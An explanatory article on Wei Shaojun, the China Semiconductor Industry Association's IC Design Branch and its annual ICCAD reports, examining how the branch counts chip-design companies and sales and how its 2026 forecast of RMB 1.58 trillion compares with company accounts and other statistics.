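# Wei Shaojun, China's IC Design Branch and the annual ICCAD reports on the chip-design industry

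## The IC Design Branch, its conference and its chairman

The IC Design Branch of the China Semiconductor Industry Association (CSIA), a trade body, serves companies that design integrated circuits, or chips. Its chairman, the Tsinghua University professor Wei Shaojun, reports each year at the branch's conference and exhibition, ICCAD, on how many chip-design companies China has, what they sell and where he thinks they are weak. At the Beijing meeting in November 2026, he forecast that chip-design sales would rise 89.4% that year to RMB 1.58 trillion. Wei has also argued that China should stop depending on the US company Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the parallel processors most used to train and run AI models.

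### How companies design and make a chip

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries transistors (tiny switches), often billions of them, and the wiring between them. Design begins with a specification of what the chip must do, how fast, and on how much power. Engineers then describe the circuit's behaviour in a specialised language. For standard parts such as processor cores, they usually license a ready-made block, called IP (intellectual property). Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns the description into a network of logic gates, places the gates on the silicon, routes the wires and simulates the result to catch errors. Engineers send the finished layout to the manufacturer as a file, a step called tape-out. Mistakes not caught by then are expensive, because the manufacturer makes physical masks from the file and a correction usually means new masks.

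The manufacturer projects the pattern through the masks onto a silicon wafer one layer at a time, etching and depositing material between layers. Each generation of this technology is called a process node and is named in nanometres; a smaller number means denser and usually more efficient chips. Some companies, such as the Chinese memory maker YMTC, both design and manufacture chips. Foundries, such as TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC on the mainland, make chips to other companies' designs. Companies that design and sell chips but pay others to make them are "fabless", meaning without a fabrication plant, which is why the IC Design Branch is also called the Fabless Chapter in English.

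In the last step, packaging, specialist firms cut the wafer into individual chips, test them and mount each one in a housing with electrical contacts. Advanced packaging connects several chips close together, side by side or stacked, so that they work as one.

A fabless company needs no factory, so it is comparatively cheap to start, but it depends on its suppliers. Its chip layout follows the design rules of one foundry's process, so switching foundries means redoing much of the physical design. It also rents its EDA software, largely from American suppliers. US export controls limit the sale to China of advanced chips, chip-making equipment and design software, and they can affect a Chinese fabless company in several ways. Its software supplier may have to stop serving it. A foreign foundry may have to refuse its order, because the rules also cover some chips made outside the United States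 with American technology. A Chinese foundry can accept the order but may lack the equipment for the newest nodes.

Stewart Randall of the consultancy Intralink, who has attended ICCAD for nearly a decade, saw this dependence at the 2025 exhibition. He reported for TechNode that TSMC and Samsung had stands, as did the EDA suppliers Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens and the processor-IP company Arm. Most of the AI-chip and GPU companies he spoke to admitted to taping out at TSMC or using US design software. His account is based on one visitor's conversations and doesn't specify how many of the companies used TSMC. But it is probably right about the general picture, because a Chinese AI-chip company has little to gain by exaggerating such ties when talking to a foreign consultant.

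### CSIA, the branch and the state

CSIA dates from 1990, according to ZoomInfo, a commercial database and not a strong source for this. Some of its leaders come from the companies it represents. Its chairman, Chen Nanxiang, also chairs YMTC, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged CSIA*. The association covers the whole industry, and the branch brings together the design companies within it. Under Chinese rules, a branch has no legal personality separate from its parent association, so Wei speaks at ICCAD under CSIA's name.

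Besides running the conference, the branch compiles figures on the design industry and advocates for it publicly. In June 2026, Wei told a chip summit in Shenzhen that the industry had roughly enough junior and mid-level staff but too few senior ones, and recommended better talent policies, according to 每日经济新闻's *中国半导体行业协会魏少军：八成以上集成电路设计企业为小微企业* (2026). CSIA runs a separate, larger trade fair, IC China, with the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research institute. Jufair's *China (Beijing) International Semiconductor Expo (IC China)*, a trade-fair listing, lists the 2026 edition for 12–14 November in Beijing, a week before ICCAD opened in the same city.

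Chinese trade associations developed under government ministries, and Beijing has spent a decade trying to loosen the tie. In July 2015 the Communist Party and government leadership published a plan to separate nearly 70,000 associations and chambers of commerce from the authorities that supervised them, according to China Development Brief's *Plan to “decouple” industry associations and chambers of commerce*. 王 (2016), writing in *扎实推进行业协会商会与行政机关脱钩改革* as a member of China's cabinet, the State Council, said the separation had to cover organisation, functions, assets and finances, personnel, and the handling of Party work and foreign affairs. The same article makes stronger Party-building the top priority of the reform, so associations that leave their ministries remain within the Party's reach.

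Ten authorities later extended the reform to associations at every level of government, according to LexisNexis. An official list of 795 national associations, 北京市人社局's *全国性行业协会商会脱钩改革名单*, includes CSIA at number 80. It names the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology as CSIA's supervising body and marks the association "to be decoupled". The software and solar-power associations, under the same ministry, had already separated by then. CSIA may have separated since, so the list does not establish its status in 2026.

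Other episodes also show CSIA's tie to the state. In 2006 the World Semiconductor Council, a body of national and regional chip associations, invited CSIA to apply for membership. Liu (2006) reported in *Group set to join world council* that CSIA's then chairman, Yu Zhongyu, expected the Chinese government to ratify the accession agreement "very soon". A trade body independent of the state would not have needed this ratification. The talks had run since 2001, through a dispute over a Chinese policy that capped the value-added tax burden on domestic chip makers at 3%, while imports paid 17%. The council and its American member complained in 2003, and China scrapped the policy in 2004. In 2018 CSIA co-hosted the IC China fair in Shanghai under the "guidance" of the industry ministry and the city government, according to 诸 and 张 (2018) in *IC产业须采取开放包容的态度*.

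### The yearly conference

Accounts of when ICCAD began differ by a year. SemiWiki's *2025 ICCAD*, which reproduces the organisers' description, gives 1994, while CNToolbox's *2026 32nd Integrated Circuit Design Industry Exhibition* gives 1995. The numbering favours 1995, since the 2023 meeting was the 29th and the 2026 meeting the 32nd, which puts the first in 1995 at one meeting a year. The 1994 date can be right only if the organisers skipped a year or counted from a founding decision.

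The meeting moves from city to city, and eighteen had hosted it by 2025, from Dalian in the north-east to Hong Kong. The recent sequence is Guangzhou (2023), Shanghai (2024), Chengdu (2025) and Beijing (2026). The organisers fit each year's theme to the host's electronics industry and pair the national meeting with a local one. Secure-IC's *CSIA* (2020), an exhibitor's notice, shows that they paired the "CSIA – ICCAD 2020 Annual Conference" with a Chongqing summit on chip innovation. The present name, ICCAD-Expo, puts more emphasis on the trade fair. Hosting appeals to cities because it lets them show their own chip companies to customers, suppliers and investors from the whole country.

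The 32nd meeting, on 19 and 20 November 2026, shows the current format. It was held in Yizhuang, a development zone in south-east Beijing with more than 400 chip companies, under the theme "Chips gather in Beijing, intelligence connects the world". The programme had one summit for all attendees and nine specialised forums on topics including AI, automotive chips and computing chips. Next door, more than 400 exhibitors filled 20,000 square metres, and attendance passed 10,000, according to 北京日报's *今年国产芯片销售额预计超1.58万亿元* (2026), a report in the capital's Party newspaper. The exhibitors worked in chip design, IP, foundries, packaging and testing, equipment and materials. One Beijing company offered to develop custom AI chips, and another showed display chips that use AI to sharpen the picture on gaming phones.

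The organisers of the 2025 meeting in Chengdu expected industry leaders, technical experts, government officials and representatives of other associations to attend, according to CNToolbox's *2025 31st Integrated Circuit Design Industry Exhibition*. The meeting had six themed forums, on subjects including EDA, foundry processes and investment. Foreign suppliers come because Chinese design companies are their customers.

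Wei gives his keynote at the summit. Gao (2023), reporting from Guangzhou for the trade outlet JW Insights, called it "widely anticipated". The speech combines a statistical report on the year with an argument about what the industry should make of the numbers, and the audience is made up largely of the companies he has counted. The title can come from either part of the speech. In Guangzhou it was "Enhancing Chip Product Competitiveness", while CNToolbox announced the Chengdu speech as a "Report on the Current Status and Development of China's Integrated Circuit Design Industry".

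An unrelated research conference, the International Conference on Computer-Aided Design, has the same initials. Two professional societies, the IEEE and the ACM, sponsor it jointly, and it met in San Jose, California, in 2026, according to IEEE CAS's *2026 IEEE/ACM International Conference On Computer Aided Design (ICCAD)*. It covers the methods behind EDA software, and the call for papers for ICCAD (2026) lists topics from logic synthesis and verification to hardware security. The two events are easy to confuse because Gao's report also expands the Chinese meeting's initials as "Computer-Aided Design". A reference to sales totals or company counts "at ICCAD" almost certainly means the Chinese event.

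### Wei Shaojun

Wei took a master's degree at Tsinghua in 1984 and a doctorate at the Faculté Polytechnique de Mons in Belgium in 1991, and between the two worked as a research engineer at a Belgian subsidiary of Siemens, according to the World Economic Forum's *Wei Shaojun* profile. From 1995 to 1998 he was deputy chief engineer of the China Academy of Telecommunications Technology, which was under the ministry then in charge of the information industry. He then moved to Datang Telecom, a state-owned maker of telecoms equipment. A biography from the conference organiser ISES lists him as president and chief executive of Datang Telecom Technology and chief technology officer of its parent group between 2001 and 2006. It also lists him as a former head of the group's chip company, Datang Microelectronics, so he has run the kind of business he now reports on. In 2020 the IEEE's circuits and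 systems society gave him an award for pioneering work on the design and mass production of chips, including those in electronic identity cards.

Wei was a professor at Tsinghua by 2008 and became head of its department of micro- and nanoelectronics in 2010. He researches methods for designing very large circuits and reconfigurable computing, which uses chips whose internal connections software can rearrange for each task. Reconfigurable chips are one of the proposed alternatives to GPUs, so he may have a stake in the debate over them. He still teaches and lectures. In late November 2026 he spoke on AI and semiconductors at a training course of the Changjiang Industry Group. 新浪网's *魏少军：人工智能正以前所未有的力度重塑产业格局* (2026) reported the talk and identified him by his Tsinghua title.

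He has held public posts in both industry and the state. He is a vice-chairman of CSIA and heads its design branch. He also sits on the National Integrated Circuit Industry Development Advisory Committee, which advises the government. Earlier he was technical head of a national research programme on core electronic devices, high-end chips and basic software, and he convened the microelectronics theme of the 863 Programme, a state plan for high technology. The ISES biography, from August 2025, also lists him as director of a memory-chip research institute in Beijing.

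His title at the branch seems to have changed in 2026. In June 每日经济新闻 called him its *lishizhang* (理事长), or chairman. In November both 北京日报 and 金融界's *魏少军教授：2026年中国芯片行业销售预计实现1.58万亿元* (2026) called him *zhuren* (主任), or director. No announcement of an election, handover or reorganisation between those months has been found, and he gave the annual report in November as in earlier years. The two November reports cover the same event, and the word in both may come from the same conference material. Wei most likely holds the same office, and either the branch has renamed it or only its press material uses the new title. "Chairman" remains the usual English word.

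None of these posts gives Wei the power to make policy. Ministries do that, and associations are among those they consult. In May 2023, for example, the industry ministry published draft rules on which chip companies could claim a tax reduction. According to its notice, 工信部's *公开征求对《关于2023年度享受增值税加计抵减政策的集成电路企业清单制定工作有关要求的通知》的意见* (2023), officials had first asked leading companies and industry associations for their views. The public then had until 27 June to comment. A body like CSIA has influence during that first consultation. Wei's seat on the advisory committee gives him another way to reach officials, and his years in state programmes make it likely that they listen.

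Wei's speeches are the informed opinions of someone close to policymakers, and they can anticipate or contradict government policy. In January 2026, after Washington eased its restrictions on exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Wei was among the industry figures who urged caution about buying it, according to DIGITIMES. Chinese companies could disregard this advice from a trade-body leader, but the government decided whether they could import the chips.

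## The yearly count of companies and sales

At the Beijing meeting, Wei counted about 4,324 chip-design companies in 20 cities and forecast 2026 sales of RMB 1,582.53 billion, up 89.4% from the RMB 835.73 billion he gave for design companies a year earlier. The forecast is therefore for design companies, although 北京日报 described the sales as those of China's "chip industry".

### How the branch counts

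No published description of the branch's method has been found, and press reports of the speeches do not name the suppliers of the data. The branch breaks its totals down by city, so local industry associations or city authorities probably collect the numbers. No list of the 20 cities has been found either, but in earlier years the branch's figures covered Shanghai, Beijing, Shenzhen, Hangzhou, Nanjing, Wuhan, Dalian and Hong Kong, among others.

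The 2018 speech shows most clearly how the branch builds its total. *魏少军：IC设计业超常规发展可期* (诸, 2018), a report for the trade newspaper 中国电子报 (China Electronics News), gives the number of companies and their sales in eight product groups. The company counts add up to exactly 1,698, the national total, and the sales figures to exactly RMB 257.696 billion. So the branch counts each company, with all its sales, in a single group. None of the groups was for memory chips.

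The branch seems to count local offices as separate companies. The number of companies rose from 736 in 2015 to 1,362 in 2016. Kishimoto (2020), in *中国半導体（IC）産業の発展状況*, a working paper from a Japanese research institute, attributes this partly to local governments that gave existing design companies incentives to open local offices. Those incentives could hardly have raised the count if the branch had counted each office as part of its parent company. Kishimoto also cites the 2014 national chip policy and a wave of start-ups founded by people returning from study abroad.

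Local tallies are much smaller. For 2017, Kishimoto reports 116 design companies in Shanghai, more than 80 in Beijing and more than 100 in Shenzhen. The three cities had 68% of the branch's sales total that year, but by these tallies only about a fifth of its 1,380 companies. The local tallies may leave out very small companies that the branch counts. Foreign ownership does not seem to exclude a company either, since Kishimoto's rankings of design companies include the Chinese arm of Japan's NEC Electronics and the Taiwanese-owned FocalTech.

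Huawei's unlisted chip subsidiary, HiSilicon, was almost certainly in the count in 2017. The branch put Shenzhen's design sales that year at RMB 57.92 billion, and HiSilicon, which is based there, sold RMB 36.1 billion. If the count had left it out, the city's other companies would have had to sell that whole RMB 57.92 billion, more than twice what they probably sold. HiSilicon is probably still in the count, since the DIGITIMES headline *Huawei lifts Shenzhen to China's No. 2 chip design hub* credits Huawei with the city's position in the 2025 forecast.

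Memory makers are harder to classify. GigaDevice is a fabless designer of memory chips, so it belongs in the count. CXMT, China's main maker of DRAM (the working memory of computers and servers), has its own factories, so it should fall under manufacturing. But the distinction is not always applied strictly. Hangzhou Silan, which also runs factories, appears in every top ten of design companies that Kishimoto reproduces for 2005 to 2017, and a widely used stock-market classification puts CXMT among digital-chip designers. It is not known whether Wei's 2026 total includes CXMT. Because memory prices rose so steeply that year, including or excluding it could change the growth rate considerably.

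### Forecasts and revisions

Wei speaks in November or December, months before companies publish their annual accounts, so his figure for the year combines sales already made with an estimate of the rest. In November 2023, for example, he was still using half-year results to describe listed companies' profits, according to Gao.

Wei's growth rates show that he compares each year's sales with the previous year's forecast rather than with a final figure. His RMB 577.4 billion for 2023 was 8% above the RMB 534.57 billion he had forecast for 2022. The published growth rates for 2024, 2025 and 2026 also match, to the first decimal place, the rates calculated from the previous year's forecast. The figure for 2017, which the branch issued that December, reappeared unchanged in the 2018 speech. The branch may hold corrected figures, but Wei has not used them in his speeches.

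This weakens the growth rates more than the totals. If the 2025 forecast was too low, part of the 89.4% rise reported for 2026 took place in 2025. Any company the branch first counted in 2026 would also add all its sales to that year's growth.

The table combines Kishimoto's company counts with the figures from Wei's speeches. Sales for 2016 and the company count for 2022 are calculated from the next year's total and increase.

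| Year | Companies | Sales (RMB billion) | Growth in sales |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2000 | 98 | – | – |
| 2005 | 479 | – | – |
| 2010 | 582 | – | – |
| 2015 | 736 | – | – |
| 2016 | 1,362 | 151.9 | – |
| 2017 | 1,380 | 194.60 | 28.2% |
| 2018 | 1,698 | 257.70 | 32.4% |
| 2021 | – | 458.69 | – |
| 2022 | 3,243 | 534.57 | 16.5% |
| 2023 | 3,451 | 577.4 | 8.0% |
| 2024 | 3,626 | 646.04 | 11.9% |
| 2025 | 3,901 | 835.73 | 29.4% |
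| 2026 | 4,324 | 1,582.53 | 89.4% |

The branch seems to update the company count once a year. In June 2026, according to 每日经济新闻, Wei still gave the previous November's figure of about 3,900 companies. The latest rise in sales came mostly from higher average sales per company, which grew by 71% in 2026, from RMB 214 million to RMB 366 million, while the number of companies grew by 11%.

### Long-term growth and Wei's outlooks

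In Chengdu in 2025, Wei said that design sales had grown by an average of 19.6% a year from 2006 to 2025, and that design was the only part of the chip industry that had never shrunk since records began (鉅亨網, 2025). A year earlier, he had put the figure at 24.8% for 2004 to 2023, according to *中国芯片设计业要摈弃“路径依赖”* (姬, 2024).

The two averages are hard to reconcile. Over 19 years of growth, the older one implies sales of about RMB 8.6 billion in 2004 and the newer one about RMB 28 billion in 2006, so sales would have had to more than triple in two years. Kishimoto's data suggest a lower total for 2006, about RMB 21 billion, since the ten largest design companies sold RMB 8.3 billion that year and the top ten usually had around 40% of the market. Growth from that base to 2025 averages about 21.5% a year, so Wei's 19.6% is, if anything, slightly low.

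The claim of unbroken growth is plausible. Every year in the table with a growth rate shows a rise, and the slowest growth was in 2023, when the world semiconductor market shrank by 8.2%. China's chip industry as a whole shrank in 2008 and 2009, so at least one part other than design has declined. But the branch's figures include price rises and an expanding set of companies, both of which make a fall less likely. Design sales have not always grown faster than the world market. In 2024 they grew 11.9%, against a world forecast of 19% from WSTS, the industry's statistics body. In 2025 they were ahead again, growing 29.4% against the 22% WSTS forecast reported in 中国电子报's review of the semiconductor industry in 2025.

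Wei's longer-term forecasts have been both too high and too low. In 2018 he told the industry that it would beat the state's target of RMB 350 billion for 2020, and that growth of 25% a year would take it past RMB 400 billion. 沈 (2022), in *中国集成电路设计产业仍处于高速增长期*, reported that growth in 2022, at 16.5%, was lower than in the two years before. Sales in 2021 were RMB 458.69 billion, so sales in 2020 must have been below RMB 394 billion, short of the RMB 400 billion Wei forecast. The industry very probably met the state's target, because a miss would have required growth of more than 31% in 2021.

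Wei's 2025 forecast was far too cautious. He expected the industry's sales to reach or pass RMB 1 trillion by 2030, helped by AI and electric cars. That required growth of only 3.7% a year, less than a fifth of the 19.6% long-term average he gave in the same speech. At the average rate, sales would have reached almost exactly RMB 1 trillion in 2026. His forecast for 2026 is now 58% above the RMB 1 trillion he had expected by 2030.

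### The leading cities

Shenzhen had the highest chip-design sales of any city in 2017, at RMB 57.92 billion, ahead of Shanghai with 37.69 billion and Beijing with 36.50 billion. In 2018 Beijing overtook Shanghai, and Hong Kong grew fastest, at 133%. By 2025 Shanghai was first. Shenzhen was second, with forecast sales of RMB 204.23 billion, and Shenzhen's share of the national total had fallen from 30% in 2017 to 24%. Shenzhen probably lost its lead because US restrictions cut HiSilicon off from TSMC in 2020.

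Wei also ranks cities by the number of companies with sales above RMB 100 million. In 2025 Shanghai had 115, Beijing 107, Hangzhou 86, Shenzhen 80 and Nanjing 77. Shenzhen ranks fourth by this count but second in sales, as one would expect of a city with one very large company. The Yangtze delta, the region around Shanghai, had half of the 831 such companies nationwide.

A city needed sales of RMB 36.6 billion to enter the top ten in 2026, up from RMB 17.16 billion, according to 金融界. This more than twofold rise shows that the boom extended beyond the three or four largest centres. It may overstate growth in the tenth city, though, because a newcomer higher up the ranking would also have raised the threshold.

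### What drove the jump in 2026

Wei attributes the 89.4% rise mainly to demand for chips to train and run large AI models, according to 199IT's *集成电路设计分会：2026年国内芯片销售额将突破1.5万亿元，同比增长89%* (2026). Company accounts allow a partial test of this explanation. *算力存储双驱动 芯片设计行业迎高光时刻* (吴 and 李, 2026), a newspaper analysis of half-year results, covers the 37 of 55 listed digital-chip designers that had reported by 25 August. These companies' combined sales rose 76.45% to RMB 127.5 billion, an increase of about RMB 55.2 billion. The article gives sales and growth for four of the large companies, which is enough to calculate how much each contributed to the increase.

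| Company | Main products | Sales, first half of 2026 (RMB billion) | Growth | Increase (RMB billion) | Share of total increase |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Longsys | Memory | 24.09 | 136.3% | 13.9 | 25.2% |
| GigaDevice | Memory | 11.57 | 178.7% | 7.4 | 13.4% |
| Hygon | Server processors, AI chips | 9.10 | 66.5% | 3.6 | 6.6% |
| Cambricon | AI chips | 6.00 | 108.1% | 3.1 | 5.6% |
| Other 33 companies | Various | 76.7 | 55% | 27.2 | 49.2% |

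The two memory companies accounted for about 39% of the increase, and Cambricon and Hygon for about 12%, so AI processors themselves were a fairly small part of the rise, at least among these companies. Memory's total share is higher than 39% because the other 33 companies include more memory makers, such as Puya.

This is consistent with Wei's view, since AI also raises demand for memory. An AI server needs much more memory than an ordinary one because a large model's parameters must be held in memory close to the processors that use them. Gong Chao, a researcher at Tongji University whom 吴 and 李 interviewed, named AI servers' demand for high-end memory as the main cause of the boom. But the memory business is also cyclical, with wide price swings, and it was at a low point in the first half of 2025. Part of the growth is a recovery that would have come without AI, though it would probably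 have been weaker. The accounts don't show exactly how much of the growth came from AI and how much from the cycle.

Profits suggest that higher prices caused much of the sales growth. The 37 companies' combined net profit rose fivefold, and its share of sales rose from 11% to 31%. Longsys's net profit rose from RMB 15 million to RMB 10.6 billion while its sales slightly more than doubled, which extra volume alone could not explain. Export data show a similar pattern. Du reports in *128 Semiconductor Companies on STAR Market Post Combined Revenue* that the value of China's chip exports rose 72.6% in the first two months of 2026, as the number of chips rose 13% and prices rose 52%. Those exports include chips from foreign-owned factories in China, so they are only indirect evidence about Chinese design companies. Demand was also uneven. Sales fell 30% at Bestechnic, which makes chips for wireless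 earphones.

The accounts support Wei's claim of a boom, but the 37 companies' half-year sales, when doubled, come to only about 16% of his total for the year. If these companies kept growing at 76%, the others in his count would together have had to grow by about 92% to reach his total. Some large companies that could have grown that fast are missing from the sample. HiSilicon publishes no such accounts, and CXMT was among the 18 listed companies that had not yet reported. Growth may also have sped up in the second half of the year.

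Figures from Shanghai are harder to reconcile with the forecast. The city's whole chip industry, including factories and equipment makers, had sales of nearly RMB 580 billion in 2025 and grew by just over 20% in the first eight months of 2026, according to *2026工博会“国芯展”首秀，上海集成电路产业规模保持强劲增长* (张, 2026). Design must have made up at least 35% of the 2025 sales, since Shanghai ranked above Shenzhen, which had design sales of RMB 204 billion. If design in Shanghai had grown by 89%, it would have raised the city's total by more than 31% even with no growth in the rest of the industry. Either design grew much more slowly in Shanghai, the largest design city, than in the rest of the country, or much of the growth came after August, or the city and the branch define the industry differently. Until the annual accounts appear in spring 2027, the 89.4% forecast is best read as a sign of very fast growth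 and not as a precise measurement.

### How the total compares with other statistics

Several other figures that appear to measure the same industry differ in which companies they include and the stage of the supply chain at which they measure sales.

| Statistic | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Wei's total | RMB 835.7 billion ($118.0 billion), 2025 | Forecast sales of design companies in China, wherever their chips are made |
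| CSIA's design-sector figure | RMB 207.3 billion, 2017 | Sales of the design sector over a completed year |
| STAR Market total | More than RMB 360 billion, 2025 | Revenue of 128 listed semiconductor companies of all kinds |
| TechInsights' production figure | $33.6 billion, 2025 | Chips made in China, including in foreign-owned factories |
| TechInsights' market figure | $183.0 billion, 2025 | Chips sold in China, whoever makes them |

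CSIA's own statistics, which divide the industry into design, manufacturing and packaging, are the closest match to Wei's. For 2017, Kishimoto gives a total of RMB 541.13 billion, of which design made up 38.3%, or RMB 207.3 billion. That is 6.5% more than Wei's RMB 194.6 billion, a small enough gap to suggest that both figures cover much the same companies.

The three-sector total counts some money twice, because a design company's sales include what it has paid a foundry, and the foundry reports that payment as its own sales. Wei used this total in August 2022, when he put the industry's 2021 revenue at RMB 1,045.8 billion, of which design was about 44% (Li, 2022, *Wei Shaojun: China's IC industry will develop better*). Shanghai's claim to 30% of the national industry implies a total of roughly RMB 1.9 trillion for 2025, and Wei's design figure for that year is 43% of that total. His 2025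 level therefore looks consistent with the rest of the statistics, though this comparison does not test the jump that followed.

Stock-exchange totals are more reliable for the companies they cover because they come from the companies' published results. The 128 chip companies on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies, include manufacturers and equipment suppliers, while many design companies are listed elsewhere or not at all. Revenue at the 128 companies rose 25% in 2025, not far from the 29.4% growth Wei forecast for chip design.

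The largest gap is with TechInsights' *McClean Report November 2025* (2025), whose figure for chips made in China is less than a third of Wei's total. TechInsights counts chips by the location of the factory. Wei's total therefore includes a processor that a Shanghai company designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan, but TechInsights' figure does not, while a memory chip from Samsung's factory in Xi'an counts only in TechInsights' figure. The gap is consistent with Chinese designers buying much of their manufacturing abroad, but it doesn't measure how much, because a finished chip sells for more than the foundry charges to make it. Dividing Wei's total by the $183 billion market would also give a misleading measure of self-sufficiency, because Chinese designers sell abroad too. One of them, Montage Technology, earned more than 70% of its 2025 revenue there.

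## The weaknesses Wei reports

At the Shanghai meeting in December 2024, Wei named four problems: low concentration, mid- and low-end products, rising operating costs and "involution", a Chinese term for competition that exhausts companies without making any of them better off. Sales growth had also fallen behind the world market that year, according to Geopolitechs's English summary of the speech. The boom has since removed that worry. Wei repeated the complaint about low-end products in Chengdu in 2025. In Shenzhen in June 2026, he again cited the number of very small companies and added a shortage of senior engineers. 北京日报's account of his November 2026 speech contains advice for the industry but none of these complaints.

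### Company size and consolidation

According to 每日经济新闻, Wei said in Shenzhen that 87% of China's roughly 3,900 chip-design companies had fewer than 100 staff, a share he considered too high. The figure evidently dates from the previous November, when 3,375 of 3,901 companies (86.5%) had fewer than 100 staff and only 39 had more than 1,000. Stewart Randall, who gave those numbers in TechNode, noted that the share was the same as in 2024.

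A company with a small staff is not necessarily weak. In 2025, 831 companies had sales above RMB 100 million but 526 had 100 or more staff, so at least 305 companies passed RMB 100 million in sales with fewer than 100 people. A fabless company can sell that much with few staff because its foundry and packaging suppliers employ the people who make its chips. Some of the smallest companies in the count are probably local offices of larger ones.

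Sales are a better measure, and they show that China has a great many weak design companies that account for very little of what the industry sells. According to Randall, 2,061 companies sold less than $1.4 million (about RMB 10 million) each in 2025, and another 783 sold less than $7 million (about RMB 50 million). That leaves 226 companies between RMB 50 million and RMB 100 million. Even if all 3,070 companies had sold the maximum for their band, their sales would have totaled about RMB 82 billion, less than 10% of the industry's total.

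The industry's growth has not reduced the number of small companies. The table gives average sales per company, calculated from Wei's totals, and the number of companies with sales above and below RMB 100 million.

| Year | Average sales (RMB million) | Companies above RMB 100 million | Share of all companies | Companies below |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 167 | 625 | 18.1% | 2,826 |
| 2024 | 178 | 731 | 20.2% | 2,895 |
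| 2025 | 214 | 831 | 21.3% | 3,070 |
| 2026 | 366 | 947 | 21.9% | 3,377 |

The number of companies below the line grew by 482 between 2024 and 2026, even though average sales more than doubled. In 2026 alone, the number below the line grew by 307, or 10%, and the number above it grew by 116, or 14%. The number above the line had grown at about the same rate in 2025, although total sales grew three times as fast in 2026.

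This suggests that the typical company's sales grew more slowly than the industry total. If every design company had increased its sales by 89.4%, nearly all of the 226 just below the line in 2025 would have crossed it, and more than 1,000 would now be above it. Either the growth went mainly to companies that were already large, or the forecast total is too high.

A government figure gives some reason to doubt the total. China's industry ministry put chip-design revenue in the first half of 2026 at RMB 236.5 billion, up 20.1%, according to 每日经济新闻's *工信部：上半年集成电路设计收入2365亿元 同比增长20.1%* (2026). The ministry counts chip design as part of information technology services, and its figure is so far below Wei's that it must cover fewer companies or less of their revenue. Growth on the ministry's measure also accelerated, from 14.0% in the first quarter to about 26% in the second. But if Wei's 2025 total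 had grown by 20.1%, average sales in 2026 would have been about RMB 232 million instead of RMB 366 million, so the rise in average company size is much less certain than the rise in the number of companies.

Sales at the ten largest Chinese design companies fell by 3.7% in 2024 while the industry grew by 11.9%, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Sales at the world's ten largest design companies grew by 49%, according to TrendForce's *Global Top 10 IC Design Houses See 49% YoY Growth in 2024* (2025). That contrast is mostly due to Nvidia, whose sales rose 125%. The other nine grew by about 12%.

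The 3.7% fall is also hard to reconcile with what is known about individual companies. TechInsights' *McClean Report June 2025* (2025) says HiSilicon's sales at least doubled in 2024, and CSIS itself lists HiSilicon, Will Semiconductor, Hygon and GigaDevice as companies whose sales rose. If all four were among the ten, sales at the other six must have fallen steeply. The ranking may have left out HiSilicon, which publishes no accounts. It is therefore safer to conclude that the leaders failed to gain ground in 2024 than that their sales fell.

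### Why small companies survive

Small design companies survive partly because they need no factory and partly because many have funding besides sales revenue. Local governments have offered design companies incentives to open offices, which gives each city a reason to keep its own companies in business. According to CSIS, the first two phases of the national chip fund committed billions of dollars to fabless companies and to companies that both design and manufacture, and the third phase is larger. These commitments may not have gone to the smallest companies, but they encourage private investors to expect state support for the industry.

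The stock market gives those investors a way to get their money back. Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies speed up IPOs in 2026* (2026) describes a wave of share offerings driven by demand for AI computing. One applicant, XPHOR, a Shanghai maker of chips that process signals as light, planned to raise RMB 2.43 billion. The hope of such an offering gives venture investors good reason to fund a loss-making company for another year and its founders good reason to refuse a modest takeover bid.

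Not all small companies can get this money. 吴 and 李 report in their analysis of the half-year results that smaller designers face tighter financing, faster technological change and dependence on a few customers. They expect companies without distinctive technology to be bought or to close in the next cycle. CSIS also thought that many companies would probably go bankrupt. The number of companies has nevertheless risen by almost 700 since 2024. No figures for closures have been found, so many companies may have failed while even more opened.

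Randall wants the number of companies to stop growing and argues that China needs mergers to produce companies that can compete globally. Companies that design nearly identical chips each pay for their own engineers, software licences and masks, then cut prices to win the same customers. The strongest reply is that nobody knows in advance which chip will sell, and a failed design company costs far less than a failed factory. Randall's own report gives the example of Spacemit and Sophgo, which moved from designing processor blocks based on RISC-V, an open instruction set, to making server chips. He had not seen other countries develop this product on a similar scale.

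Small companies are useful as experiments if the failed ones close and their engineers move to better ones. In China the engineers move, but easy funding can keep failed companies open. The 2,061 companies with sales below RMB 10 million are the hardest to justify, except for those that are very new or are really offices of larger companies. Mergers alone would not help much, since combining two companies that make the same cheap product would not improve the product. A stronger company may also prefer to hire a rival's engineers rather than buy the business.

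In 2024, Wei made five recommendations that relied on competition, and none called for mergers. He warned that companies will fail if they chase demand created by government policy and neglect their products. Competition works slowly as a remedy when investors and local governments can postpone these failures.

### Product mix

According to 鉅亨網, communications and consumer chips made up 66.48% of design sales in 2025, while computer chips made up 7.7%, compared with an international average of 25%. Wei took this as evidence that Chinese products were still in the low to middle range. A year earlier, he had put the computer chip share at around 10%. Both shares work out to about RMB 64 billion, so computer chip sales barely grew in 2025, while the industry as a whole grew by 29.4%.

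By 2025 growth had picked up, but the product mix had not improved. This counts against Wei's claim in 2024, reported by TrendForce, that slower growth showed the industry was becoming more rational and moving from expansion to quality.

No product split for 2026 has been found, and it is unclear whether the branch counts AI chips as computer chips, the obvious group. If it still puts all of a company's sales in one group, as it did in 2018, HiSilicon's AI processors probably count as communications chips, because the company has long sold mainly chips for phones and networks. The 7.7% would then understate Chinese companies' sales of computing chips. The international figure of 25% may also be based on a different method, such as classifying each chip by its use.

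The gap is still too wide to explain easily by classification alone. Computer chips would need sales of about RMB 396 billion, six times their 2025 level, to reach 25% of Wei's 2026 total. Hygon and Cambricon, which make server processors and AI chips, together sold RMB 15.1 billion in the first half of 2026. The share could have come close to 25% only if the branch counted Huawei's AI chips or much of the memory business as computer chips.

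Wei infers product quality from product group, and that inference is weaker than the numbers. The main processor of a 5G phone is a communications chip and among the hardest chips to design, whereas a simple controller in a computer is cheap. However, Randall supports Wei on this point, describing most of the industry's sales as mid-to-low-end consumer and telecoms chips. He found in 2025 that the newer AI and automotive designers had made little difference overall.

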